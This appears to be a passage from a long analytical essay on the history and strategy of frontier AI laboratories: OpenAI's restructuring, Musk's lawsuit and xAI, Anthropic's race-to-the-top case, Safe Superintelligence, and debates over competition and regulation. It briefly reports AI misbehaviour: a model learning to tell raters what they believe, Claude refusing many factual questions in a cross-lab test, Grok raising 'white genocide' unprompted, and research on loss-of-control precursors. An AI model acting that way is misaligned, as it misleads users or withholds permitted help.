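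Musk was wrong about OpenAI's future, but he had forecast what would happen if it did not change, and it did. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Altman explained in a private message in 2022 that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the capital it needed and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity".

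The cap on investors' returns would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Below the cap, investors in the for-profit arm had the usual reasons to want growth and new products. The nonprofit's board could overrule them, but a board that depends on investors for next year's computing power will find that hard.

OpenAI's choice also tied it to Microsoft, another of the largest technology companies. When Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing in September 2016 on condition that it promote Microsoft's products, Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous, and the two sides dropped the condition. Eight years later he complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. "Subsidiary" is too strong, because OpenAI had other large investors by 2026 and a nonprofit foundation still appoints its board. But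 the founders could not afford the independence from the largest technology companies that they had wanted.

### How openness narrowed

OpenAI's leaders had begun planning to be less open within a month of the launch. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is blacked out in the court papers, warned Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The writer pointed to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Should AI Be Open?*

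Sutskever summarised the essay for Musk. It concerns a hard takeoff, in which an AI system improves so fast that it soon leaves all others behind. If a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, and OpenAI has published everything, an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware can skip the safety work and reach a hard takeoff first. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

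OpenAI quoted this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to secrecy, but it left out the end of Sutskever's sentence. In the court exhibit, he goes on to say that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Openness therefore helped a poorer laboratory attract researchers who wanted to publish. (Brockman gave Musk a more public-spirited reason two months later, writing that OpenAI would do whatever most benefited the world and that giving research away was best for now.)

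OpenAI's founders had promised to strongly encourage paper writing, but two years later, in January 2018, Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing." When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing both competition and safety.

The safety reason for secrecy is serious, because a published method can help careless developers as much as careful ones. But secrecy also protects a company's lead, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive mattered more. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI described its mission as making useful tools widely available, including a free version of its AI for hundreds of millions of people.

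Giving people access to ChatGPT is a different way to distribute AI from the one Brockman described in 2016. A laboratory that publishes its methods helps others build systems of about the same strength, which could then restrain its own. A ChatGPT customer uses OpenAI's system on OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI can withdraw access. Many people may benefit from such a service, but they gain little power over the company that provides it.

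### The promise to stop and assist

In January 2018, while Musk was predicting that OpenAI would fail, Brockman wrote to him that its biggest tool was "the moral high ground". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He argued that to keep the moral high ground, the laboratory had to put more effort into safety and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a race to the finish.

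In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

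Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI and would help it instead. That would create the conditions Hassabis wanted, with one careful laboratory in front.

But the clause applies only if OpenAI decides that the other project shares its values and takes safety seriously. The founders started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, so the clause may never have applied to the rival they feared most. For it to apply, they would have had to change their minds about Google when a mistake would do the most harm.

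The trigger also requires a forecast. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, which is high enough to meet the condition, but gives itself a 65% chance. It can then conclude that the rival will not get there first, and keep going. The rival may have made the opposite estimate, since each laboratory knows its own unreleased work best and has good reason to be optimistic about it. In a close race, which is when a promise to stop would be most useful, both sides can honestly believe they are ahead.

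OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate for its help, but OpenAI has kept competing with it. It is unclear how far OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. It has changed its legal structure twice since 2018, and the Charter gave rivals no contract to enforce. It would also be much harder for OpenAI to stop competing now. Brockman was planning for a staff of 100 at the end of 2018, all paid by donors, whereas OpenAI now has investors and a very large number of customers who would lose out.

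### Musk starts again with xAI

When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he said there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google and that he would build one at Tesla. Fortune (2023) reports that he had hoped OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google and was unhappy with what it had become. Five years after leaving, when OpenAI was itself a leader, he returned to the idea with xAI, which was meant to be a counterweight to both companies.

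According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk started xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. His critics saw this as an attempt to catch up. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so a pause would have held it back while barely affecting a new company that had no model.

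The timing does not show whether Musk was sincere. He had warned about AI for years, and someone who would prefer a general pause may still want his own laboratory in case there isn't one. But he was asking his rivals to stop while preparing to compete with them, which gave them good reason to doubt him.

The pause had not happened by July, when xAI was publicly announced. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligent AI aligned with human interests. Altman had cited Google as the reason to start OpenAI in 2015, and Musk was now citing OpenAI, which they had started together, as the reason to start xAI. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can make the same argument, so it sets no limit on the number of laboratories.

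xAI's stated purpose was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk had described the idea in a television interview in April, when he proposed an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible. He thought this might be the best path to safety. An AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out human beings, he argued, because they are an interesting part of it.

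### Whether a truth-seeking AI would be safer

Musk's argument has two steps, and both have problems. First, developers train an AI system to want to understand the universe. Second, the system keeps people alive because it finds them interesting.

Developers do not know how to give an AI system a particular goal and check that the system has adopted it, which is a large part of the alignment problem. If a company rewards its model for answers that human raters judge to be true, the model may learn to care about the truth or to say what the raters believe. Both kinds of model behave alike as long as the raters are right, so the company cannot tell from good training results which one it has built. This difficulty is the same whether the goal is truth or something else, such as kindness.

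The second step conflates interest with concern. Biologists find mice very interesting, and breed and kill millions of them to learn more. A curious AI might keep some people alive but treat them in ways they would hate. It might also decide that it could learn more by using the planet's resources for telescopes and computers. The argument works only if people are more interesting to the AI than anything else it could do with the space and energy they use.

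Accurate beliefs also do not produce good aims by themselves. A doctor and a poisoner may know the same facts about arsenic. A better understanding of the world would make an AI system with harmful aims more effective at pursuing them.

A better argument for truthfulness is that people can supervise an AI system more easily if it is honest with them. A system that accurately reports its plans, mistakes and doubts gives its developers a chance to correct it. But a system can be curious about the universe without being honest towards people, just as a good spy is keen to find out the truth and skilled at hiding it. Training a model to be reliably honest about itself would be an advance in safety if xAI could do it, whether or not the model cared about the universe.

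Even a successful truth-seeking AI would not settle the question of who controls it, because somebody at the company has to decide what counts as true during training. Brockman and Sutskever had refused to give Musk that kind of authority over OpenAI, but at xAI he did not have to negotiate with them.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk also went to court to undo what OpenAI had become. He first sued in early 2024, and in August of that year he brought the case that went to trial, against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. He accused them of "stealing a charity". He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit's assets to private profit, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

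Musk wanted the court to reverse OpenAI's conversion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and award damages. Reports put the damages he sought at $134 billion (The Decoder, 2026), $150 billion (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) and more than $180 billion (Capital Brief).

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had been unconditional. They also told the court that the company had needed to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, The Decoder reports. Both sides were appealing to the argument for founding OpenAI. Musk said that the company had betrayed its purpose by becoming a business, while OpenAI said that only a business could afford to be a counterweight to Google, much as Musk himself had argued in 2018.

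The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He filed the lawsuit in August 2024, so a claim with a three-year limit could cover only harm from August 2021 onward. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the different claims, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

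The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, as Musk alleged. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept or broke its founding promises. It also leaves open how far the founders of a nonprofit laboratory may turn it into a business after collecting donations for a public purpose.

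Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not appeal immediately because other claims in the case were undecided, and a party must normally wait for the whole case to end. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis from after 10 August, reports that she had not granted it and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his statement that he would appeal. Some headlines about an appeal refer to a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Blumberg reported in July, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, that xAI had given notice of an appeal in that case.

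The remaining claims in the Oakland case concern competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, Mondaq reports, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. She also appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition, and its lead lawyer described Musk's case as an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

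Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones. They claim that Apple and OpenAI worked together to keep out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms and has always denied that its arrangement with OpenAI was exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. If he refuses, a jury will hear it from 15 March 2027.

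## Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and the case for safety-minded laboratories

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, decided he would do better to leave the company than to try to change it, as Musk later did in court. At the end of 2020 he, his sister Daniela and five colleagues quit to start Anthropic. Several of them had built GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, so OpenAI lost some of the people who best understood such models to a new competitor.

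### Why they left OpenAI

At first, Anthropic's founders talked mostly about research. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela described the company as a "focused research bet" by a small group that agreed about AI and safety. Dario said they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and wanted one that made every strategic decision around the bet.

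He explained the bet in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). The group believed models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers trained them with more computing power. It also believed that computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers had to work on alignment as well.

His later accounts focus more on the people leading OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said the group had not felt that OpenAI's leadership was "taking these things seriously". The Decoder reports that he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. According to Business Today (2026), he asked in June 2026 why anyone would argue with someone they did not trust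 and whose vision they did not share. Daniela put it more gently in an interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, saying they were "running towards something versus running away from something".

Amodei may have become franker over time, or years of rivalry may have affected his memory. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a competing explanation from a May 2021 Financial Times report, in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion. Amodei denies that the group left over the Microsoft deal or because it disliked commercialisation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says he helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, though he recalls many discussions about how to do the deal. The two accounts are compatible if the group objected to how OpenAI handled Microsoft's money and not to taking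 it, and Anthropic itself later took billions from Google and Amazon.

### The argument for a careful laboratory at the frontier

Anthropic gave its reasons at length in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and Amodei returned to them in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it.
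2. Some of the research needed to make it safe is possible only with the most capable models.
3. A laboratory that has such models can influence its rivals and the law.
4. Careful people should therefore run one.

The evidence that powerful AI was coming was that models improved steadily as they grew. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. In 2023 the company thought these trends supported a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

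Scaling laws predict what will happen if companies keep spending, but they don't show that companies have to. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation affects which uses of a technology make money. Anthropic's founders had also helped to bring powerful AI closer by building GPT-3. The claim that the race would continue without any one company is easier to believe in 2026 than it was in 2021, partly because so many people acted on it.

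Anthropic gave several reasons for needing large models. The most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and corrects its answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require evidence from large models.

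Amodei gave an example of such a surprise in the 2022 podcast. A model's general ability to predict text improves smoothly with size, but particular skills can appear suddenly. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the sum right 70% or 80% of the time. If a dangerous skill appeared the same way, researchers who had studied only the smaller model would have no warning.

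This is a good argument for having access to large models, but it doesn't show how much safety researchers could learn from the models of the time. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have made little sense because the models were so weak. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Yet in 2022 he had described existing models as a laboratory for future problems. These views can both be true, since a weak model may be good enough for developing a method but not useful enough to justify slowing the industry. But the less researchers could learn from those early models, the more the case for founding Anthropic in 2021 depends on the influence it would have later.

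Some of that influence is on governments. By July 2023 Amodei had met President Biden and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and was advising governments to write rules for the AI that would exist two years later. That December his co-founder Jared Kaplan gave evidence to a Senate forum on catastrophic risks. His *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) repeated the company's reasons for being founded. Lawmakers would probably have paid less attention to a small institute with no model of its own.

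Companies can also use their influence over the law to hurt competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" and said this was not a race to the top. Nvidia has its own interest in the dispute, because Anthropic wants the American government to restrict chip exports.

In his November essay, Amodei said the whole plan should be judged by whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe it directly.

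### How a race to the top works

Amodei's answer to competitive pressure is what he calls a race to the top, by which he means adopting a safer practice, showing that a company can succeed with it, and relying on recruits, customers and the press to make rivals adopt it too. The term doesn't refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His favourite example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

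Suppose ten researchers have offers from both Anthropic and a rival, and four choose Anthropic because it has a team studying how models work internally. The rival may think it lost them because the salary was too low. Once the four explain their choice, the rival can see that a similar team might help it hire the next four. It will probably pay for one if the team costs less than the researchers are worth to it.

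That condition limits what the mechanism can do. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford a research team. Holding back a finished model for six months is expensive, and a company would need to value those recruits very highly to copy the delay.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the November essay in December 2026. He likes the practice but sees how it could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety work, whatever attracted them. The rival may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. If the practice is good, this mistake is harmless, but companies may also copy whatever is fashionable among applicants.

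Amodei's main example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that Anthropic had worked on it for years with no commercial use and published the results. He said that the work attracted recruits, who told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. But some of Anthropic's founders had done this kind of research at OpenAI and Google before they left. OpenAI may therefore have been partly rebuilding what it had lost, and other researchers may have found the work interesting. Amodei's account is plausible, but he has a strong interest in believing it.

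### Two practices that spread

Published safety frameworks are a better test because they have dates. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company sorted models into levels of danger, much as biology laboratories sort germs, and promised stricter safeguards at each higher level. A level-three model, for example, might let an unskilled person do weapons work that would otherwise take a doctorate in virology. Anthropic would have to train such a model to refuse to help with that work, and make the model harder to steal. Amodei presented the policy to governments on 1 November, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

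OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies had all followed within a few months. OpenAI did, but DeepMind took eight months, and Meta and xAI took until early 2025.

Governments also pushed for frameworks of this kind, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. The later frameworks were therefore partly a response to government pressure and partly to Anthropic's example. Anthropic still deserves credit for showing what such a document could look like. It is harder to say how much the documents improved safety, because a company can copy the format and set itself easier conditions.

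In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. Altman was answering Amodei's essay, so there is little doubt that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. By December, however, Mowshowitz judged that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

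### One more competitor

Anthropic has always known that it might make the race worse. In 2023 it wrote that it must not let research done for safety speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei says the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race.

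OpenAI started a race anyway when it released ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, a false rumour about Anthropic's plans hurried that release. If that is right, Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI from reacting to what it thought Anthropic might do.

OpenAI and Google would probably have raced each other without Anthropic, as its defenders can argue, but perhaps more slowly. The founders' departure had opposite effects on OpenAI, which lost both people who made its models more capable and people who argued for caution. Amodei thinks setting an example from outside changes a company more than arguing with its boss.

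The objection became more serious as Anthropic caught up. In 2023 it justified releasing Claude partly on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and boasting to investors of a $30 trillion market. The research argument explains why a safety laboratory needs models near the frontier, but not why it should be ahead of everyone else.

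Amodei's reason is that the leading company has more power to raise the others' standards, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and encouraging its rivals to do the same. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

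Whether he is right depends on how much the extra influence improves safety for each month it speeds up progress. Amodei points out that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### "Someone worse would build it"

Altman used this argument against Google in 2015, and Musk later used it against OpenAI. Amodei's version is mostly about governments. He writes that if companies like his do not build AI, the world loses its benefits or authoritarian powers get it instead.

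Almost anyone can argue that they should build AI because someone worse would otherwise build it. This argument justifies building AI only if the technology would arrive at about the same time anyway and the person making the argument would be more careful. People are poor judges of their own carefulness, especially when a flattering judgment also lets them do work they enjoy and may make them rich.

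A new laboratory also rarely replaces the one its founders distrust. Google kept developing AI after OpenAI started, and OpenAI kept developing it after Anthropic started. If careful people start a laboratory because they expect someone worse to build advanced AI, both groups will usually end up building it.

Amodei's answer to this, which he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that the aim was not to have "one particular good guy", and that it doesn't matter who wins as long as companies copy each other's good practices. This is a better case for Anthropic than the claim that its founders are more trustworthy, but it fails if the copying is too weak to make up for the extra competition.

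In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei's case about authoritarian states needs more support. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he asks what a Chinese lead would consist of, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Mowshowitz thinks America is far enough ahead to manage the risk during a pause. If so, "China would do it" is a weak reason to go as fast as possible, though it is still a reason to watch the size of the lead.

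### When influence runs downward

The pressures that spread good practices can also spread bad ones. A researcher may prefer the company with the most computing power, and a customer may want the newest model immediately. If one laboratory shortens its testing to attract them, the others have a reason to do the same.

In *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that the company's 2023 statement did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would have strong reasons to speed up, or explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's account of recruits and customers answers the complaint about other laboratories. The complaint about incentives became harder to answer in 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

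Daniela Amodei told her Stanford interviewer that safety and revenue conflict less than people expect. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which don't want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers. But she said the tension was now about time, because models were improving faster than the company could understand their risks, and customers wanted them immediately. A business can tell whether Claude invents figures in a report, but it has much less reason to wait while Anthropic investigates a danger that would mostly affect other people.

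A leading company can also influence others by relaxing a rule. Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in 2026, and companies that had copied the original could cite the new version just as easily. Dubach concludes in *Two Anthropics* that the belief that powerful AI is coming anyway is holding up well, but that the belief that Anthropic will lead its rivals to raise their standards is in doubt.

### Whether anyone should build it

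Some critics think a careful laboratory is the wrong goal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes responses to Amodei's September essay that ranged from calling it a marketing ploy to demanding that the industry stop completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing researchers on AI risk, made the best-known case for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so it would kill everyone whichever company built it.

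Anthropic itself acknowledged in a 2023 statement that they could be right. It described an optimistic case in which existing safety methods are nearly enough, an intermediate case in which success takes a lot of work, and a pessimistic case in which safety is essentially unsolvable. In the pessimistic case, Anthropic wrote, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and its job would be to prove this and raise the alarm.

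It is hard to know when to raise the alarm. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. A laboratory that waits for proof before stopping could therefore build the dangerous system while looking for evidence. In 2023 the company's answer was to assume that it might be in a bad case unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, but it did not say how much evidence that would take.

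In November 2026 Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this.

Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei would, the main obstacle is getting others to agree. If he wouldn't, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety, and he owes people a much better argument for that confidence. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of things going wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%. Someone who accepts that figure may reasonably want the most careful company to go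 ahead, but a company's care won't reassure someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

### Safe Superintelligence and the refusal to sell

Ilya Sutskever agreed that careful people should build very powerful AI, but he did not want to compete for customers in the meantime. He started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He and his co-founders announced that the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing until it had built one. They argued that without product launches, short-term commercial pressure would not distort their work. They still planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead.

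SSI's plan resembles the secluded research centre that Hassabis once imagined. Because SSI has no chatbot, it avoids the pressure Anthropic faces to respond when a rival releases a new one. But it also gives up most of the influence that Anthropic has. Without customers, SSI cannot show that safety is good for business, and rivals cannot copy practices they never see. Its best chance of making the world safer is to succeed at its research.

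Secrecy also makes testing harder. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. If he is right, a laboratory that releases nothing until it has built a superintelligence will discover some of its mistakes when they are most dangerous. Releasing weaker systems first would reveal problems earlier, but would draw SSI into the competition it was meant to avoid.

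SSI has not escaped competition for money and staff either. Its investors will presumably want a return, and it has already lost Gross to Meta. If SSI starts selling the model that one investor says is nearly ready, Sutskever will have given up his original plan, and the company will have to decide how long to test each new version while its rivals release theirs.

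## The case that competition protects the public

Defenders of competition believe that customers and rivals make a laboratory more careful, whereas Sutskever saw commercial pressure as a threat to safety work. These defenders include investors, an economist and a campaigner against monopolies, and they give different reasons.

### Four defenders and their reasons

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that people exaggerate the danger of AI. He wrote that AI is a machine and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He worried more about a small group imposing its values on AI, which he expected to become "the control layer for everything in the world" (Fortune, 2023). According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted large companies and start-ups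 to build AI aggressively, without a cartel that the government protected from competition.

His business partner, Ben Horowitz, emphasises open models, which anyone can download and change. In a July 2026 conversation for their firm's own show, he described open-source AI as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed what would happen if a few laboratories came to dominate (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, *Ben Horowitz*, 2026).

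The economist Tyler Cowen focuses more on what governments can achieve. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises his March column, in which he argued against nationalising AI because private companies had built the strongest models, even in China. According to the column's subtitle in The Free Press, it is tempting for the government to put brakes on AI, but "our enemies won't". When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." These are arguments that slowing down would fail or backfire, and someone could accept them and still doubt that competition makes AI safer.

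*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), cites Horowitz and Cory Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Doctorow, a novelist and longtime critic of technology monopolies, is an unlikely ally for venture capitalists. Horowitz invests in companies that hope to challenge the incumbents, whereas Doctorow distrusts large technology companies in general. A person can share Doctorow's dislike of monopolies and still want AI to develop slowly.

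### How competition could make AI safer

Businesses that buy AI have their own reasons to want it secure. In 2023 Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after employees put confidential code into ChatGPT. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. OpenAI had a clear commercial reason to make that promise, and it has more reason to protect data when a rival offers better protection. But Samsung was protecting its own secrets, so the case is weak evidence that businesses will pay to protect anyone else.

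Failures can also damage companies' reputations and lead to legal claims. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist messages. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had misinformed him about a discount. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and the airline paid it, so such rulings put pressure on AI developers only if their business customers pass the cost back or demand better products.

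Rivals can find faults that a company has missed or would prefer not to publicise. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were more likely than its own to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

Open models allow many more people to do such testing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading open models. It found that the basic building blocks of a loss of human control were already present and that researchers could measure them. In an open letter that July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, Microsoft and other signatories argued that many teams could find and repair weaknesses in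 open models, while closed ones might fail in ways outsiders could not detect. (Publishing everything may also weaken the motive to race, since a laboratory cannot keep a lead it gives away.)

Amodei disputed part of this in a reply that Anthropic published. He doubted that wide access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers, citing biological weapons as an example. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If outsiders find a dangerous fault, the developer can fix the next version, but the people most likely to misuse the old version have no reason to replace it.

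Having several developers also makes it harder for one company's mistakes or values to affect everyone. In May 2025 xAI's Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Other companies' chatbots did not behave this way, so users could see that something was wrong with Grok and switch to another chatbot. Rivals also give users an alternative when a service fails. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* describes how models were offline for almost three weeks in 2026, disrupting the organisations that used them.

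This protection depends on the models being different. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Engine notes that some American officials suspected the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's most powerful one. If distillation is common, several competing models could share a mistake that began in one of them.

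### Do calls for caution protect incumbents?

Andreessen compares people who want AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. He divides Prohibition's supporters into Baptists, who sincerely believed alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers, who stood to get rich by selling it illegally (Fortune, 2023). He thinks the bootleggers in AI are large companies that expect regulation to keep out start-ups and open-source competitors.

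Regulation can keep out new competitors even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose a licence costs $50 million in testing and legal work. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but a start-up that has raised $20 million could not enter the market. Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, accused the largest technology companies of using Senate forums to advocate licensing that would largely cut out competitors.

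PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that critics accused Anthropic in July 2026 of wanting to ban open models, and that the open-weights letter eventually had 77 signatories. Anthropic was the only major frontier laboratory that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Amodei replied that the company had never sought a ban. He wrote that barring American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping the people he feared. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

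The people making the accusation have interests too. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policies the number one threat to start-ups, which their firm invests in. Nvidia sells chips to companies that build or run open models. Techdirt quotes a report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that tighter restrictions would cement the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI.

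Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned in September that the regulations Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). If he is right, his Anthropic shares would benefit from the policy he opposes, which makes his criticism more persuasive. But he also invests in many other start-ups, so he has financial interests on both sides.

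A proposal's details are better evidence of its purpose than speeches supporting it. Tests that apply only to highly capable models leave most start-ups alone, especially if independent people run them. A licence that existing companies help to award would be more suspicious. Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, which counts in his favour, though a start-up competing at the frontier would still have to pass the tests.

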